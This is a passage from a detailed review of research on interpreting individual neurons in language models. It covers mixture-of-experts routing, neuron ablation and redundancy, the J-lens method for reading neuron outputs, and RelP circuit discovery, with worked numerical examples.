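The study doesn't test whether each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that fires on every comma has one role even though it is active on many tokens, and a neuron that fires on only ten words in a million could have several. So the results don't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which the group plans to check in a separate study by labeling neurons.

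It also recalculated the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a shared expert that processes every token, whatever the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched and excluded it from the 92.2%. With the shared expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. (A shared expert with 512 neurons would give this figure, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%.) If the shared expert's neurons can be removed like the others, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. That is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma 3 models needed.

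### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models might be easier to interpret than those in dense models because the router has already sorted the tokens. Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar in interpretability. But Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons detected concepts better in mixture-of-experts models, though part of the advantage may have come from measuring each neuron only on the tokens its expert received.

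The inneratom-ai group found that the strongest activations of expert neurons fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router sent to the expert. In two models, the group then sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore came from dividing up the tokens. The group has not repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

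Suppose a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model has weights that make it respond equally to brackets, surnames and chemical names, but the router sends only brackets to its expert. The neuron then fires only on brackets. It is polysemantic if judged by its weights alone, but monosemantic if judged by its role in the computation, because the model never uses the other responses. A researcher studying this model can reasonably call it a bracket neuron, but can infer little from it about dense models, where the same neuron would fire on all three.

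Routing doesn't explain everything about which neurons are active. The overlap that Zhou and colleagues found between two samples of text from the same domain could arise just because the router sends both samples to the same experts. To allow for this, the researchers kept the number of selected neurons in each expert the same and calculated the overlap expected if the neurons within it were chosen at random:

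expected overlap = (1/k) Σ c_e c′_e / N

Here k is the size of each set, N is the number of neurons in an expert, and c_e and c′_e are the numbers selected from expert e in the two samples. If each sample selects 100 of an expert's 512 neurons, about 20 should match by chance. In the six models, the real overlap exceeded the overlap expected by chance by 22 to 40 percentage points on average. The subject therefore affects which neurons are most active within an expert as well as which experts the router picks.

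In the same six models, Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons selected for only one domain. Between 66% and 83% of a domain's exclusive neurons were in experts that held an unusually high share of them, and these experts made up only 13–23% of all experts. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains, so labelling a whole expert "medicine" or "code" would be less accurate than labelling its neurons.

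Sparse routing may even make the feed-forward block's output harder to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on 10 billion tokens each. They studied the numbers in the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not the neurons inside the block. A language model described what each number responded to, and they scored each description by how much better it fitted new examples than a description written for another number.

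The dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture-of-experts model only 0.268. In a standard design, every chosen expert can contribute to every number in the output, so their contributions are added together. When Mankash and colleagues gave each expert its own number to write to, the score rose to 0.523. This fits with the better results for expert neurons, since an expert can contain specialised neurons even if its output is mixed with other experts' outputs. A result for one kind of unit may therefore not hold for another in the same model.

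### Roles that neurons share

A researcher who removes neurons one at a time can miss a role that several of them share.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found small neuron circuits for tasks chosen in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) later looked for groups of neurons with a common role in Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model. They instead ran the model on 10 million prompts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped neurons that were influential together more often than expected.

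One group contains six neurons in six different layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. For the following test, they removed nearly all the other neurons in the six layers, then removed members of the group as well:

| Members of the group kept | Average KL divergence |
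|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All except the layer 14, layer 12 and layer 5 neurons | 2.20 |
| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron can produce most of its group's effect alone, but removing only that neuron makes almost no difference because the others compensate. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

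Groups of up to 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A group counted only if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the tested layers preserved the prediction. Shilov and colleagues regard 10.3% as the share their method could find, not as an upper limit. Predictions on the remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the method missed.

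These results support the idea that neurons have reusable roles, but they can't show how many roles each neuron has, because the grouping algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of detail, even if the neuron takes part in several computations.

In a more striking example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons associated with the film lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. Yavuz points out that this shows the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no others could have the same effect.

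Yavuz tested a similar effect in three smaller models. To answer a question such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model first has to identify the main character, Simba, as an intermediate answer. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on a question whose right answer was "Simba". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

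Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that fewer than 12 changes were usually enough to switch the model's preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

The labels for such groups can also be misleading. When Yavuz replaced a group's activations with those from an unrelated question, the model's preference for the correct answer typically still fell by 85–92%, so much of the effect came from disrupting the answer rather than from inserting "Simba". A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, so anyone who calls a group "the *Lion King* neurons" should also test it with activations from other questions.

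### The critics of the essay

MIT Technology Review reported several objections to Cammarata's essay on 19 October 2026, three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their results. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that article, Chris Potts thought that the essay did not make the underlying problems any easier, besides calling it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thought that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. (IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) describes Nanda as disputing the essay, which sounds stronger than this remark.)

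The November study partly meets the objection that the essay was only a hunch, because it reports specific tests that others can repeat. The inneratom-ai group has already repeated one of them. But the tests cover only one model in detail, and they don't show that explaining a model's behaviour has become easy.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other, because they refer to different things. Someone could have an accurate description of nearly every neuron and still not know how a model writes a proof or comes to refuse a request, because that depends on how thousands of neurons work together. There is no agreed way to measure what share of a model's workings people understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement that very little is known. Cammarata accepts part of this criticism. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far,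 that the findings were not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that one original aim of the field was to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. Strong activations and dominant modes in ordinary text may reveal little about such situations. A neuron's "Tornado" mode could be too rare to affect any average and still determine what the model does on an unusual prompt. Researchers could check for this by running the detection test on prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour and looking for strong activations that the descriptions fail to predict.

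## Tracing what a neuron adds to the model's output

A neuron's rare uses are hard to find by searching text, but its output vector w is the same on every text. If researchers can work out which words w makes more likely, they can describe what the neuron contributes without first finding a pattern in its inputs.

### Turning a vector into words

The model scores each token by comparing the final residual stream vector with a fixed vector for that token. The simplest way to interpret a neuron's output vector w is to compare it directly with these token vectors, a method called the logit lens. This method ignores the layers between the neuron and the output, which may transform w, so the results are often meaningless for neurons in earlier layers.

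Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that takes the later layers into account, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt, and choose a layer and a token.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final vector for that token and for every later one. The matrix of these effects is called the Jacobian.
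3. Repeat this for other tokens and for 1,000 prompts, and average the results. Each layer then has a single matrix J.
4. Multiply the vector of interest by J. This estimates what the vector becomes, on average, by the final layer.
5. Compare the result with the model's vector for each token, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

For a neuron, the score of a token with vector u is

score = u · (J w)

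For the neuron's negative pole, −w replaces w, which reverses the ranking.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the token vectors are (1, 0) for "violin" and (0, 1) for "John", and a neuron has w = (1, 0). The logit lens gives "violin" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if later layers usually respond to w by removing most of it and writing to the second dimension, J w might be (0.1, 0.8), and the J-lens would give "John" the higher score.

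Gurnee and colleagues average over many prompts because the result from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to produce a word and whatever the model is doing in that prompt. But averaging can hide a large effect that occurs in few contexts. If w raises the score of "Colorado" by 2 in every context, and that of "Tornado" by 10 in 1% of contexts and by nothing elsewhere, the averages are 2 and 0.1. "Tornado" could rank below hundreds of tokens that w slightly promotes everywhere.

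The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it reveals little about entropy neurons, for example. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to a minority of token positions that corrupt the average. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It finds the intermediate concepts that a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the original.

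Gurnee and colleagues mainly used the lens on whole residual stream vectors. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. A single neuron adds only a small part of such a vector, so a clear list of words for w doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output. Showing that requires an intervention such as ablation.

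### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The main example is the "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It responds to unrelated inputs, including text about a password cracker and an apostle, which is less surprising so late in the model. Only three layers follow, and by then the model has to turn what it has computed into a particular next token. The password cracker and the apostle are both named John, so the model could use the same neuron for both even if it had kept them entirely separate in earlier layers. A middle-layer neuron that responded to both would be more puzzling.

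The example also suggests a better description of the neuron's inputs, such as "fires when the next word is likely to be 'John'". If this is right, questions about John Lennon should activate the neuron, but not questions about other password crackers. If questions about only some Johns activate it, the description is too broad, even though the neuron always adds the same name.

### Why "at once" matters

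The John neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test even though unrelated inputs activate it, because it makes the same contribution each time. A gated neuron could also pass if it added "John" when its activation had one sign and "violin" when it had the other, since its activation can't be both positive and negative on the same token.

Even a single pole can contribute different concepts on different occasions, if "contribute" means changing the model's predictions. Suppose an output vector raises the scores of "John" and "violin" by 3 each. This multiplies the odds of each word relative to the unaffected ones by about 20, but the visible effect depends on which word was already plausible:

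| Passage | "John" before | "John" after | "violin" before | "violin" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the Gospels | 10% | 69% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Concert review | 0.01% | 0.07% | 10% | 69% |

Someone who looked only at the predictions would see one concept in each passage, even though the vector shows two both times. Shone and Dunlap describe their finding as being about what neurons add to the residual stream. If they judged the vectors themselves, the low rate would suggest that neurons like this one are also rare, but if they judged the effects in each passage, such neurons could be common.

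The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons. Suppose 5% of neurons always add two unrelated concepts but fire a tenth as often as the others. In a random sample of activations, only about 0.5% of cases would be mixed. Taking the same number of activations from each of a random set of neurons would give about 5%.

The test is still informative because, under superposition, a neuron shared by unrelated concepts could easily have an output vector that blends them, and the low rate suggests that such blends rarely have a noticeable effect. But the test can't replace one of the neuron's inputs or of its role, such as the count of modes by Tigges and colleagues.

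### Moving an output to another layer

Another common objection to studying neurons is that a model seems to represent the same concept differently in different layers. If so, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 might mean something else in layer 15, and researchers would have to interpret every layer separately.

Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is partly expected, because the residual stream carries w forward unless a later component removes it, so a vector added in layer 10 is normally still present in layer 15. Adding it in layer 15 instead changes only whether the layers in between can respond to it. The finding therefore suggests that these layers usually don't change the vector's meaning.

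This need not conflict with the J-lens, which has a separate matrix for each layer because representations change. The words "roughly" and "most layers" allow for such changes. Gurnee and colleagues also find the largest differences at the two ends of the network, where the early layers give mostly noise and the last few switch from abstract concepts to the predicted next token.

A shared set of meanings would make it easier to find neurons that work together. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, each in a different layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel. We would expect such a group if neurons in different layers can add the same thing to the model's output.

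### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stored it. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model could reach the answer through several paths.

A simple example shows how a group of neurons can produce a fact that none of them stores. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France. One group of neurons promotes French cities and another promotes capitals:

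| | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the "French city" neurons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Added by the "capital" neurons | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the three cities start with equal scores, Paris becomes about 7.4 times as likely as either of the others. If each group consists of ten neurons that add 0.2 each, removing any one of them has little effect. A researcher would have to remove all ten "French city" neurons to make Rome as likely as Paris. Every neuron in this example is monosemantic, but the fact depends on 20 of them.

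But "related to the fact" is a fairly easy standard to meet. Many of the neurons active on a question about France probably have something to do with France, whether or not they help produce the answer. A fair comparison would be between the neurons that affect the answer and others that are equally active on the same question but don't affect it. A stricter test would be to predict which wrong answer the model gives when neurons are removed. Removing the "French city" neurons should make it name other capitals, and removing the "capital" neurons should make it name other French cities.

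### How few neurons carry a behaviour

Arora and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started from a behaviour and looked for the smallest set of neurons that reproduces it, which they call a circuit. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the model should give a higher probability to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it.

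To find a circuit, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the scores of the two verbs:

contribution = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how much the difference in scores would change per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on "secretaries" and 0.5 on "secretary", and the sensitivity is 0.3, its contribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45.

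The sensitivity is hard to estimate because the effect passes through many nonlinear operations. An older method, Integrated Gradients, averages the sensitivity over several intermediate activations. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant. For Swish(z) = z × 1/(1 + e^(−z)), it holds the second factor at its current value, so the output becomes proportional to z. It also holds constant the attention pattern and the factor that rescales the residual stream. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP assigns half the credit to each. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, compared with ten in their version of Integrated Gradients.

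They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average activations, and ran the original model. If m is the difference between the two verbs' scores, the main measure is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full comes from the intact model, m_circuit from keeping only the circuit, and m_none from setting every neuron to its average. If these are 4.0, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is calculated with the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and everything else kept. It should be close to zero, because otherwise neurons outside the circuit can also produce the behaviour.

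About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's 459,000, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately for each token on which it contributes.

With Integrated Gradients, these neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, but with RelP the two kinds were about equally small and faithful. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. Using neurons also avoids the uninterpretable error that autoencoders introduce by reproducing the model's activations only approximately.

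Earlier comparisons had favoured features over neurons partly because they counted each number in the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream as a neuron. A single actual neuron can change nearly all 4,096 of these numbers, so its contribution looks like it comes from thousands of units. Using the actual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

### What a small circuit leaves open

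The circuit contains only 200 neurons because the task is narrow. All the other neurons stay at their average activations, which can still supply anything that doesn't change from sentence to sentence. The 200 neurons therefore carry the difference between singular and plural, but they could not produce the sentence on their own. The larger models that inneratom-ai tested needed over 100,000 neurons per token to keep all their predictions nearly unchanged.

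A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron that detects plural nouns might also respond to chemical formulas, but testing it only on sentences about secretaries and cars wouldn't reveal this. In the toy code that represents six concepts with four neurons, the circuit for chess has only two neurons, but each also helps represent two other concepts.

Arora and colleagues looked at meaning more directly with 50 questions about state capitals. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP found 257 neurons with a substantial contribution. Using the automated descriptions by Choi and colleagues, Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

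| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "state" in English; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a constant. Scaling any group except "State" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Predicted errors like this would make the claim about facts more convincing.

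The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 257 have a clear meaning. Some labels also describe a neuron's role in this circuit better than its overall behavior. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston is in the "Dallas" group, and one for words ending in "un" helps produce "Austin". Tracing one question can't show whether each neuron has a single broader meaning or several unrelated ones.

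One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. According to its automated description, it fires on the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The intervention shows the neuron's effect on the output, which the description doesn't cover.

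In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do.
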